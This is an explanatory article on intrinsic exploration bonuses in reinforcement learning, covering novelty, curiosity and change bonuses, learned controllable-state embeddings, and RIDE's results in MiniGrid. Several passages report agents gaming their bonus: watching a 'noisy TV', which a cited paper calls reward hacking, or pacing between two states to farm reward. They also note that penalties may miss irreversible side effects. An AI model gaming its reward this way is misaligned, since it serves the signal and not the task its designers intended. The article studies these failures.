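# Intrinsic rewards that pay agents for changing their environment

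## Sparse rewards, exploration bonuses and the idea of paying for change

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and the people who set the task usually decide what earns it, such as one point for reaching the exit of a maze. This is called the extrinsic reward. To make the agent explore, many researchers add an intrinsic reward, or exploration bonus, which the training code computes from the agent's own experience.

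Some of these bonuses reward the agent for changing its environment or for being in a position to change it. A change bonus grows with the difference between one state and the next. An influence bonus grows with how much the agent's choice of action could affect what happens next. Both kinds have helped on tasks where agents learn nothing from the extrinsic reward alone. Both can also reward side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not call for and that people may not want.

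### States, actions, policies and returns

Time in these problems runs in discrete steps. At step t the environment is in a state s_t, which in a simple grid game might be the positions of the agent and every object. The agent selects an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state s_{t+1} and returns a reward r_t. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which in general gives a probability for each action in each state. An episode is a run from a starting state to an ending.

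The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over time. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines the return for an endless task as G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 350 steps away adds only about 0.03 to the return.

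### A goal behind closed doors

For example, an agent might start in the first of six rooms in a row, joined by five closed doors, with the goal in the last room. The extrinsic reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it mostly moves around the first room. If at each door it has a one-in-ten chance of getting through before the episode ends (an invented figure, and probably too high), it gets through all five doors in about one episode out of 100,000.

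Until an agent first reaches the reward, every attempt earns zero. Learning algorithms make the actions that preceded high returns more likely, so equal returns give them no basis for favoring any action. This is called the sparse-reward problem, in which the extrinsic reward is so rare that an agent acting at random almost never receives it. Amin and colleagues report that the time a random walk needs grows exponentially with the size of the environment.

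Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested a curiosity bonus on a sparse-reward task in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agent started in one room of a nine-room 3D maze, at the far end from the goal, and received +1 on arrival and nothing before. Trained on that reward alone, it did not find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

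One could instead write a denser extrinsic reward that includes a small reward for each door. Someone would have to design such a reward for each new task, which Burda and colleagues describe as a notoriously hard engineering problem, whereas an exploration bonus is meant to be reusable across tasks.

### Adding the bonus to the task reward

The usual recipe is a weighted sum:

r = r_extrinsic + ω · r_intrinsic

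The weight ω sets how much the exploration bonus counts relative to the task reward. At ω = 0 the bonus disappears. At large values the agent may collect more total reward by ignoring the task. Suppose an episode lasts at most 200 steps, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and wandering earns an average bonus of 0.5 per step before weighting. With ω = 0.001, an agent that reaches the goal at step 50 collects 1.025, while one that wanders to the end collects 0.1. With ω = 0.1, the same two agents collect 3.5 and 10, so training favours never reaching the goal.

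Too small a weight is also a problem, because the bonus may be the agent's only signal for a long time. Researchers mostly choose ω by trial and error, but Burda and colleagues did not tune it in a preliminary test on five Atari games with sparse rewards. They weighted the extrinsic reward by 1.0 and the bonus by 0.01, and scores improved in four of the five games. The right value also depends on the scale of the bonus, which can differ between environments and drift during training. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) therefore divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns.

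### Paying for novelty

The oldest recipe counts visits. If the agent has been in state s a total of N(s) times, the bonus is

r_intrinsic = 1/√N(s)

so the first visit pays 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The square root comes from statistics: uncertainty about what an action does in a state shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tries. Strehl and Littman used a bonus of this form in 2008, and could bound how far their agent would fall short of the best possible behaviour.

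Counting works when there are few states. In a video game, where the state is a screen of pixels, hardly any screen ever recurs exactly. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a model that assigns a probability to each screen. Let ρ be the probability the model gives to a screen before seeing it once more, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. The pseudo-count is then

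N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more viewing raises the model's probability for a screen from 1% to 1.98%, the screen's pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 1.0099%, the pseudo-count is about 100. A screen that has never appeared before can still have a high pseudo-count, because the model gives similar probabilities to similar screens.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps, where even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Most published agents had averaged close to zero points on it. An agent trained with the bonus learned within 50 million frames to pass consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

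### Paying for prediction errors

A second kind of bonus rewards surprise. The training code fits a forward dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and rewards the agent in proportion to the model's error. The bonus is low in places the agent has visited often, because the model has trained on plenty of data from them.

Predicting raw pixels works badly, so Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, predict an embedding instead: a list of numbers φ(s) by which a neural network represents the state. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, pays

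r_intrinsic = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

where φ̂(s_{t+1}) is the predicted embedding, φ(s_{t+1}) the actual one, and η a scaling factor.

Random network distillation uses prediction error differently. One network, with fixed random weights, turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network trains on the agent's experience to reproduce that list, and the bonus is the second network's squared error. Networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so the error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Some authors therefore classify this as a curiosity method and others as a counting method. The best agent that Burda and colleagues trained with this bonus often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

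### Noisy televisions and new mazes

Bonuses based on prediction error have a well-known flaw called the noisy TV problem. If the maze contains a television showing static, the forward model never learns to predict the next picture, so the bonus never runs out and the agent stays to watch. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats this as reward hacking, in which a policy maximises the total reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

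Prediction error can be high because the model has seen little data, because the outcome is random, because the model is too simple or lacks information, or because its training went badly. Only the shortage of data is a reason to explore. Even a perfect model can't remove the error caused by randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that the expected bonus for such a model equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is, so the agent seeks out whatever is most random. They tested this by adding a TV to their nine-room maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

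*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the method and this problem to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. It also traces a first remedy to them, which is to reward errors that shrink over time, since errors on static never do. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) includes a test in a 30 × 30 grid where half of the cells show a new random pattern on every visit. No model can get its average error on those cells below about 7.07. After 35,000 steps under one of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards, the model's average error on the predictable cells was 7.11, about the same as the minimum for the random ones. Under another of his 1991 rewards, it was 2.94.

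Random network distillation avoids randomness in the transitions differently, by using a target that is a fixed function of what the agent sees. But each burst of static is also a new observation, so it can still earn a reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still lists robust exploration near noisy TVs as an open problem.

Novelty bonuses also work poorly in procedurally generated environments, where each episode has a new layout with different room shapes, colours and object positions. This stops agents from memorising a single maze, but it also means that exact states seldom recur. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) point out in *RIDE* that the agent is likely to treat two states as different even when they differ only in something irrelevant, such as the texture of the walls. If every state is new, N(s) is 1 everywhere and the bonus is 1 at every step, whatever the agent does.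 Pseudo-counts help only to the extent that the underlying model treats rooms with such irrelevant differences as the same.

### Paying for change

A change bonus compares the state before an action with the state after it. In RIDE, the best-known version, the core of the bonus is the distance between the embeddings φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}), so the agent receives a larger reward when its action changes the representation more. That distance does not depend on whether the agent has seen the resulting state before.

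Opening a door shows how a change bonus differs from a novelty bonus. The first time an agent opens the door, it receives both, because the open door is a new sight and the state has changed. By the hundredth time, a novelty bonus based on counts over the whole of training has fallen to a tenth of its original size. The change bonus is the same as before, provided the embedding has settled, because the distance between "door closed" and "door open" has not changed. If the agent then turns to a wall with an unfamiliar picture on it, it receives the full novelty bonus even though it has changed nothing in the room. An agent that keeps opening and shutting one door receives almost no novelty bonus but continues to collect a pure change bonus, which is why RIDE adds a correction for repeated visits.

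Something similar happened in *Montezuma's Revenge* when Burda and colleagues trained agents on the random network distillation bonus alone. The agents scored best while handling objects, but had no incentive to continue once the handling became repetitive.

Psychologists also distinguished novelty from change long ago. Sun, Qian and Miao (2022), in *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, draw on Daniel Berlyne's work on what arouses curiosity and list the two as separate variables. Novelty depends on how often and how recently a stimulus has appeared and how similar it is to earlier ones, while change is the difference between two time steps.

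An influence bonus instead depends on whether the agent's actions can affect the door. If the door swings on a timer, the bonus for it is zero because the agent has no effect on it, even though the state changes. A bonus such as causal action influence rewards the agent for standing within reach of a door that it could open or leave shut.

The state usually includes the agent's own position and direction, so walking across an empty room also counts as change. In MiniGrid, the set of grid worlds on which Raileanu and Rocktäschel ran most of their tests, three of the agent's seven actions (turn left, turn right, step forward) change only its own position or direction. The embedding determines how much a change bonus rewards walking and how much it rewards opening doors. In earlier work on locomotion, Marino and colleagues rewarded only changes outside the agent's body, but that requires someone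 to divide the observation into inner and outer parts beforehand, and such a division is not always available.

### Origins in psychology and information theory

The idea that creatures find it rewarding to have an effect is older than modern reinforcement learning. In 1959 the psychologist Robert White published a paper on competence, which he defined as "an organism's capacity to interact effectively with its environment" (quoted in *Individual work-motive values*, a paper on motivation at work). Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White* describes this as his most famous contribution, because he held competence to be a basic human drive when psychoanalytic theory emphasized sex and aggression. White also wrote of an "effectance" urge, the urge to have effects, which is the part of his theory closest to a change bonus. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) distinguishes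 effectance from skill use, task performance and the growth of one's capacities, and draws on the intrinsic rewards of reinforcement learning for ways to define such concepts precisely.

Watson (1966), in *The Development and Generalization of "Contingency Awareness" in Early Infancy*, began by imagining a creature that can experience rewards but can do nothing to produce them. In kind surroundings it would survive, but it would never learn to obtain a reward. He thought a young infant was in a similar position in certain ways. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* describes an experiment in which Watson hung a toy above the crib that reacted when a two-month-old moved its head. Infants who discovered the connection moved their heads significantly more, and cooed and smiled at the toy. Infants in a control group, whose toy moved independently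 of them, showed no comparable response. This suggests that the infants were responding to their control over the toy and not just to its movement.

The influence bonuses have a more mathematical precursor in *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), which proposes a single measure of how well placed an agent is, meant to apply to a bacterium as well as a chimpanzee. One of its examples is the board game Othello, where strategy advanced once players noticed the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them. Empowerment generalises mobility to the amount of information an agent could pass, through its actions, into what it later senses. It is zero when nothing the agent does affects its own senses. It does not depend on whether the control is useful, so if an animal living in total darkness could produce a flash that its own eyes detect, evolution guided by empowerment would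 preserve both the eyes and the flash.

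## Feature spaces that keep only what the agent can control

A change bonus measured in raw pixels can be larger for a flickering lamp than for an opened door. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, a door covers 64 pixels of the image, a lamp covers 100, and each switches fully between dark and bright. The straight-line distance between the images before and after is √64 = 8 when the door opens and √100 = 10 when the lamp flickers. The agent can collect a bonus of 10 at every step by standing in front of the lamp.

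The usual remedy is to measure change in an embedding that represents what the agent can control, such as a door, and leaves out what it can't, such as a lamp. The training code can learn this embedding from the agent's states and actions, without anyone labeling objects in advance. Most later work, including RIDE, uses the method from Pathak and colleagues.

### Guessing the action from its effects

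Their code trains two networks on each transition from s_t to s_{t+1}. The inverse dynamics model computes an embedding of each state, and from the two embeddings it outputs a probability for every action that the agent might have taken in between. When the actions form a fixed list, its loss is

L_I = −log p(a_t | φ(s_t), φ(s_{t+1}))

where a_t is the action the agent really took. With four actions, random guessing gives a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, and a model that assigns the right action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. Training adjusts the embedding as well as the guessing layers, so the embedding comes to hold whatever helps to identify the action.

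The second network is the forward dynamics model. Its loss, L_F, is half the squared distance between the predicted and the actual embedding, which is the curiosity bonus without the scaling factor η. Pathak and colleagues minimise (1 − β)·L_I + β·L_F with β = 0.2, which gives the inverse loss most of the weight. The forward loss could not shape the embedding alone, because an embedding that gave every state the same numbers would be perfectly predictable and make L_F zero. Minimising L_I rules out such an embedding, since it would reduce the inverse model to random guessing.

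One test of the filter used a maze from the 3D game *Doom*. Each state was a stack of four small greyscale frames (7,056 numbers), which the embedding reduced to 288 numbers. When white noise replaced 40% of the agent's view, the agent with the learned embedding still reached a perfect score. A version that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

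### What the loss gives a reason to keep

Pathak and colleagues sort everything that can alter an observation into things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (a car with another driver), and things that do neither, such as leaves moving in a breeze. They want an embedding that covers the first two and ignores the leaves. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, write the same division as an equation. The state has parts y, w and e, and

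p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) = p(y_{t+1} | y_t, w_t, a_t) · p(w_{t+1} | w_t) · p(e_{t+1} | e_t)

The action appears only in the factor for y, the controllable part. The car belongs to w, which affects y but which the agent cannot alter, and the leaves belong to e.

A one-step inverse loss matches this division only roughly. The car improves the guess in some situations, such as when it blocks the agent so that pressing "forward" has no effect, or when the agent usually brakes on seeing a car. But the leaves also improve the guess if the agent's behaviour happens to depend on them. Bastankhah and colleagues observed this with a related method, AC-State. When the policy that collected the data responded even partly to noise, the learned representation no longer ignored the noise. L_I also doesn't penalise surplus information, so the features can encode the leaves even when they don't improve the guess.

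The embedding can also leave out things the agent controls. If the agent steps forward and knocks over a vase, its new position already shows that it stepped forward, so L_I is equally low whether or not the embedding represents the vase. The embedding is more likely to represent a door if opening it is a separate action with no other visible effect, because then only the door's movement identifies the action.

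### Counting the places the agent has been

An inverse model can also supply the states for a count-based bonus. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018) takes the term "contingency awareness" from Watson's work on infants and uses an inverse model to locate the agent on the screen. In the Atari game *Freeway*, for example, the player controls a chicken that has to cross a road, but not the cars.

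Their network divides the screen into a 9 × 9 grid. Each cell (i, j) produces a list of scores e(i, j), one per action, from the features at that place and how they have just changed. A second set of layers gives each cell a weight α(i, j), and the weights sum to 1. The guess is

p(action) = softmax( Σ α(i, j) · e(i, j) )

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. The guess can be good only if the weight falls on cells whose changes reveal the action, and in these games that is usually where the player's character stands. The cell with the most weight therefore serves as the agent's position (x, y). In the four games where Choi and colleagues checked this against the game's memory, the estimate was typically one or two cells off.

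The bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a summary of the state. With it, an agent averaged 6,635 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* after 100 million steps, while the same learning algorithm without it averaged 13. The summary needed more than the agent's position to produce that score. It combined the agent's x and y coordinates, a code for the room and the total reward so far in the episode. Choi and colleagues included the reward because position does not show whether the agent has picked up the key. In the first room, the total is 0 until the agent picks up the key, and then it becomes 100.

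This works because the game awards points for the key. If the agent pulled a lever that earned no points and barely changed how the room looked, all four numbers would stay the same, so the bonus would not reflect the change. Errors in position also lowered the score on *Private Eye*, which rose from 5,316 to 24,296 when Choi and colleagues supplied the true position from the game's memory.

### A memory of controllable states

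Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, dropped the grid and kept the whole embedding of a one-step inverse model, which they call the controllable state. At each step their agent stores the current embedding in a memory that starts empty in every episode. The bonus is large when the new embedding is far from everything in the memory:

r_episodic = 1 / ( √(Σ K(φ(s_t), φ_i)) + c )

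K(φ, φ_i) = ε / ( d²/d_m² + ε )

The sum runs over the nearest neighbours φ_i in the memory, d is the distance between the two embeddings, and d_m² is a running average of the squared distance to the furthest of these neighbours. Both c and ε are 0.001. An exact repeat has d = 0 and K = 1, while a neighbour at the typical distance has a K of about 0.001, so the sum behaves like a visit count. With ten neighbours, the bonus is about 9.9 if all are at the typical distance, about 1.0 if one is instead an exact repeat, and about 0.3 if all ten are exact repeats.

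The agent then multiplies this episodic bonus by a factor between 1 and 5, which comes from random network distillation and shrinks as a state becomes familiar over the whole of training. Because the factor never falls below 1, it never shrinks the episodic bonus, so the agent still has a reason to revisit familiar places in each new episode. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compared 24 intrinsic objectives and found this method the best at preparing agents for vision tasks that build on one another.

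To show that the learned features matter, Badia and colleagues built a maze with no extrinsic reward, in which every piece of wall changed to a random colour at every step. With the inverse-model embedding, the agent explored each new maze by following a branch to its end and then backtracking, sometimes for dozens of steps. With an untrained random embedding, it learned little beyond avoiding the walls, which end the episode. Moving back and forth between two squares was enough to keep earning intrinsic reward, because the changing colours made each visit look new.

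### E3B's elliptical bonus

Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, replaced the list of neighbours with a single matrix. Their method, E3B, also uses a one-step inverse model for φ and pays

b(s_t) = φ(s_t)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s_t), where C = Σ φ(s_i) φ(s_i)ᵀ + λI

The sum covers the earlier states of the current episode, I is the identity matrix, and the small number λ ensures that C has an inverse. C measures how much the agent has already moved along each direction of the embedding space, so dividing by it reduces the reward for moving along directions the agent has already used a lot.

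For example, if φ has two dimensions, λ = 0.1 and the agent has visited φ = (1, 0) ten times, then C has 10.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another visit to (1, 0) gives a bonus of 1/10.1, or about 0.1, while a first visit to (0, 1) gives 1/0.1 = 10. A state at (0.6, 0.8), which partly resembles the familiar one, gives about 6.4. If every state had its own coordinate, the bonus would be roughly 1/N_ep(s), where N_ep(s) is the number of visits to s in the current episode. E3B therefore generalises an episodic count to states that never recur exactly.

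Henaff and colleagues wanted this because even a clock in the observation makes exact counts fail. Observations in MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game *NetHack*, include a step counter, so no two observations in an episode are the same. NovelD, an earlier bonus that rewards only the first visit in each episode, performed poorly on them. When it counted only the agent's position, it could solve a task with several rooms but not one called Freeze, and counting only the game's text messages had the opposite result. E3B received the full observation and did well on both kinds of task. When Henaff and colleagues replaced its inverse-model embedding with a random one, or with the features of the policy network, results across the 16 tasks were significantly worse.

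The embedding in such a bonus describes one observation at a time. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) point out that the encoder in their E3B agents receives only the current observation, not the agent's memory. They add that in simple navigation tasks the bonus comes close to a count of positions. An effect that the current observation does not show, such as a door unlocked two rooms back, cannot change the bonus.

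### A switch that works three steps later

All of these bonuses use features learned from adjacent observations. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weakness, because an action's consequences may take more than two consecutive steps to appear.

Suppose a switch has an indicator light and also controls a gate across the room. At each step, the agent either presses the switch or waits, with equal probability. If it presses at step t, the light is on at step t+1 and the gate is open at step t+3. If it waits at step t, the light is off at step t+1 and the gate is shut at step t+3.

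A one-step inverse model predicts a_t from the observations at t and t+1. It can always infer a_t from the light. The gate at t+1 depends on the agent's action at t−2, so it carries no information about a_t. An embedding that contains only the light therefore reaches zero loss, and adding the gate cannot lower it. Training does not push the embedding to represent the gate, even though the agent fully controls the gate with a delay.

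Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, widen the gap between the observations. Their method, AC-State, guesses the first action on the way from one observation to another k steps later:

L = −log p(a_t | φ(s_t), φ(s_{t+k}); k)

Training draws k at random between 1 and a maximum K. For the switch, with K = 3, the lowest achievable losses are these:

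| Gap k | Embedding with the light only | Embedding with the light and the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.23 |

At k = 3, the light shows only the agent's latest choice, while the gate shows the choice the model must predict. Representing the gate halves the average loss, so training now favours including it in the features. With K = 2, the features would still leave out the gate.

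Once the embedding includes the gate, a change bonus does reward the gate's movement, but the reward arrives when the gate moves, two steps after the press that caused it. The agent has to learn that the press was responsible, which is a standard reinforcement learning problem and not difficult over such a short delay.

AC-State also limits how much the embedding can hold. It aims for the encoder with the fewest distinct codes among those that reach the lowest loss. Without such a limit, an encoder that copied the entire image, including the leaves, would reach the same loss.

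Lamb and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with nine positions, filmed for six hours among a television, flashing lights and people walking past. A separate network could recover the arm's true position from AC-State's codes 99.83% of the time, compared with 86.75% for a one-step inverse model and 20.82% for an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the image. The one-step model had merged the left, centre and right positions of the middle row, as the theory predicts for this layout. So trained networks can have this blind spot, even for differences that are obvious to the eye.

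### How far ahead a model has to look

Lamb and colleagues also give a theoretical counterexample. Six states form a ring, and the two actions move the agent one place forward or back. A one-step model makes no errors even if it gives each state the same code as the state opposite.

A longer gap does not separate these pairs. Opposite states are three places apart, and the number of steps, which the model receives as an input, already determines whether the agent has moved an odd or even number of places. If the agent can also stay put, the one-step model can still merge opposite states without error, but at k = 3 merging them makes predictions less accurate. An agent that ends up opposite its starting point must have begun by moving, while one that ends where it started may have begun by staying.

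Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, worked out in general when AC-State fails. To separate two states, the inverse loss needs a third state from which the agent can reach either of them in the same number of steps. They call the smallest such number the witness distance. Lamb and colleagues had based K on the diameter D, the most steps the agent could need to get from any state to any other. Levine and colleagues found a graph of four states where D is 3 and the witness distance is 4, so AC-State with K = 3 merges two states that the agent can choose between. When the witness distance is finite, it is at most 2D² + D, which is 21 for D = 3.

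If the dynamics are periodic, so that the agent can return to a state only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps, the witness distance can be infinite and no K is enough. Levine and colleagues fix this by adding a forward model, as Pathak and colleagues did, but they require that the current code and the action together determine the next code. They prove that this recovers the controllable state, except for differences that depend only on how many steps have passed. The ring with two actions has such a difference, because the agent can't control whether it has taken an odd or an even number of steps.

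These proofs assume finitely many controllable states, deterministic effects and observations that reveal the full state. In the switch example, the observation would have to show any press made two steps ago. Current systems often meet none of these assumptions. The method in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) has continuous states and actions, a single-step inverse model and no limit on the number of codes, and the paper acknowledges that the guarantees for multi-step models do not apply to it.

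### Representations learned from empowerment

Bastankhah and colleagues start from empowerment instead. In their version, the agent learns a set of skills, each of which is a whole policy with an index z, and it earns reward when the outcome reveals which skill it used. A network called the discriminator guesses the skill from the starting state and a later state:

q(z | φ(s_0), ψ(s⁺))

This is also an inverse model, but it identifies a whole course of behaviour, and the later state can be many steps away. It also helps with the circular problem of data that depends on noise. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that reacting to e, the irrelevant part of the state, never increases empowerment, so the best skills can ignore e. In a point maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated kitchen, varying the relevant dimensions changed the representation at least roughly a thousand times more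 than varying the noise did.

The method uses a forward embedding φ, which describes what the agent can bring about from a state, and a backward embedding ψ, which describes how the agent could have reached that state. If a coin toss decides whether a door is locked or open, regardless of what the agent did, the two cases have the same ψ. Their φ differs because the open door gives the agent more options. Two maze positions that differ only in wall colour have the same φ.

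Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the two can miss control-relevant features even when used together. They also prove that ψ alone captures all such features if actions have deterministic effects and if, for any two states, the agent can reach each in n steps from some shared starting point. That is close to the condition Levine and colleagues identified for action-guessing models.

### Effects that neither a bonus nor a penalty registers

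Side-effect penalties, which reduce the agent's reward when the state departs from a baseline, also need a measure of difference between states, and a learned embedding is an obvious candidate. If the bonus and the penalty share an embedding that gives "gate open" and "gate shut" the same code, the agent gets no bonus for opening the gate and no penalty for leaving it open. The same is true of knocking over a vase if the embedding doesn't register the change. Whether the agent does these things then depends on the extrinsic reward, which may not account for them either.

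A multi-step model would in principle recover both effects. A fallen vase shows that the agent went through it rather than around it, so it carries information about earlier actions. But AC-State's guarantee requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and Lamb and colleagues note that this rules out unsafe environments and irreversible changes. The network might still represent a broken vase, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will represent irreversible damage, which is the kind people would most want to penalize.

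Empowerment-based features have a different problem, because they define relevance by the agent's own future options. Painting a wall would not change those options, so a penalty computed from φ alone would be zero. The backward embedding could register the paint, but only if the agent had learned painting as a skill. An autoencoder would represent the wall and the vase regardless of the agent's skills, but it would also represent the flickering lamp.

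## How RIDE pays for the distance between consecutive states

RIDE is short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration. It learns its embedding as Pathak and colleagues do, but computes a different bonus from it. Their bonus compares the next state's embedding with a prediction, while RIDE's compares it with the previous state's embedding:

r_intrinsic = ‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)‖₂ / √N_ep(s_{t+1})

The numerator is the straight-line distance between the embeddings of the two states, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel treat as the impact of the action. N_ep(s_{t+1}) is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode, including this visit. For example, if an action moves the embedding from (0, 0) to (3, 4), the distance is 5. The agent receives a reward of 5 on its first visit to the new state this episode and 2.5 on its fourth.

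### The training loop

The training code handles each step as follows:

1. The policy network receives the state s_t and selects an action a_t. The environment returns the next state s_{t+1} and the extrinsic reward, which is usually 0.
2. The embedding network computes φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}), and the code measures the distance between them.
3. The code updates the episode's count for s_{t+1} and divides the distance by the square root of that count. All counts start again in the next episode.
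4. The code multiplies the result by the weight ω and adds the extrinsic reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of this sum.
5. The inverse and forward models train on the same transition, and their losses adjust the embedding.

Written as one objective, training minimises

ω_π · L_RL(θ_π) + ω_F · L_F(θ_F, θ_emb) + ω_I · L_I(θ_I, θ_emb)

Each θ stands for the parameters of one network, L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, and the weights ω_π, ω_F and ω_I set how much each loss counts. The embedding's parameters, θ_emb, appear in the forward and inverse losses but not in L_RL, so training on the reward does not update the embedding. The policy network learns a separate representation of the state.

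If the reward trained the embedding, the bonus could rise without any change in behaviour. Multiplying every number in the embedding by 10 would make every distance ten times larger, so an agent walking in circles would get ten times the bonus. Raileanu and Rocktäschel separate the networks to prevent this. They also tried using one representation for both the policy and the bonus, but it did not work.

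The separation does not fix the scale of the distances, though. An inverse model can predict the same actions from an embedding ten times larger, because its later layers can divide by ten. The forward loss would be a hundred times larger, so it pushes the distances down, but by an amount that depends on the task. A bonus of 0.05 in one maze and 0.0005 in another therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent had more impact in the first. Only bonuses for actions of the same trained agent can be compared reliably. The arbitrary scale is probably also one reason ω needs tuning. In a search over seven values between 0.001 and 1, the selected value was 0.1 for some of the mazes and 0.5 for most of the larger ones.

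Raileanu and Rocktäschel also tested a version of RIDE that measured distances between raw observations instead of embeddings. It solved none of their tasks, even though the observations were small grids of symbols with no flickering lamps or camera noise.

### Why RIDE divides by a count

Suppose a door's open and shut states lie one unit apart, and an agent spends 100 steps opening and shutting it. Without dividing by the square root of the visit count, the agent earns 1 per step, or 100 in total. With the division, the bonus for reaching either state shrinks to 1/√2 on the second visit, 1/√3 on the third and about 0.14 on the fiftieth, and the total is about 25. An agent that passes through 100 new states, each one unit from the last, earns 100 with or without the division. The difference between the two agents grows with time. After 400 steps with the division, the agent at the door has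 earned about 53, while the agent that keeps reaching new states has earned 400.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested this by removing the count. In a maze of 12 rooms, the agent without it never averaged more than about 10 different states per episode during training. After training, it went back and forth between two states. With the count, the average rose during training to about 100, and the trained agent visited each state once on its way to the goal.

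Without the count, the agent could still solve the easier mazes, but it needed more experience. This is probably because the training loss includes an entropy term that rewards the policy for keeping its choices somewhat random. Random actions sometimes broke the loop, and if the agent then reached the goal, it could learn from the extrinsic reward. Agents with neither the count nor the entropy term settled on a poor policy or failed completely.

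Another version kept the count but dropped the distance, so every first visit to a state in an episode received the same reward. This version solved none of the tasks, so the count alone does not explain RIDE's results.

Exact counts of this kind fail in richer environments such as MiniHack. Henaff and colleagues tried counting only positions or only text messages there, as they had with NovelD, but their RIDE agents earned no positive reward on either of two tasks.

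### Results in MiniGrid

Most of the experiments took place in MiniGrid, where the agent sees a square of 7 × 7 tiles in front of it. Three numbers describe each tile: the type of object, its colour, and whether a door is open. The agent cannot see through walls or closed doors. The tasks were of three kinds, and the layout changed in every episode:

- In MultiRoom, the agent has to reach a goal in the last of several rooms, opening a door between each room and the next. It has 20 steps per room.
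- In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key in one room and use it to unlock another.
- In ObstructedMaze, the doors are locked and the keys are inside boxes.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel compared RIDE with a count-based bonus (Count), random network distillation (RND) and the curiosity module ICM. All the agents had the same policy network and learned with IMPALA, a reinforcement learning algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of the environment in parallel. The researchers also compared RIDE with IMPALA with no bonus. They tuned the weight of each bonus separately and trained each kind of agent with five different random seeds.

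IMPALA without an intrinsic reward learned none of the tasks. RIDE needed less experience than the other bonuses on all of them, and its lead grew with difficulty. On the hardest tasks, only RIDE earned any reward in more than 100 million frames of training. The largest maze had 12 rooms of up to 10 × 10 tiles. After 100 million frames there, the RIDE agent was reaching the goal, the Count agent had explored about half the maze, and the RND and ICM agents were still in the first two rooms.

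Later reruns support only part of this. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, followed the same training procedure with four seeds and up to 120 million steps. MiniGrid pays 1 − 0.9·t/t_max for reaching the goal at step t, where t_max is the most steps allowed, so a score of 0.65 in the 12-room maze corresponds to about 93 steps out of 240. The final scores included these:

| Task | RIDE | RND | ICM |
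|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom, 6 rooms | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| MultiRoom, 12 rooms | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| KeyCorridorS4R3 (larger rooms) | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| KeyCorridorS5R3 (larger still) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ObstructedMaze2Dlh | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The MultiRoom result clearly replicated. But IMPALA with no bonus scored 0.91 on KeyCorridorS3R3, one of the tasks where Raileanu and Rocktäschel had found it learned nothing. RND matched RIDE on ObstructedMaze2Dlh. RIDE scored zero on the two largest KeyCorridor tasks and all four of the harder ObstructedMaze tasks.

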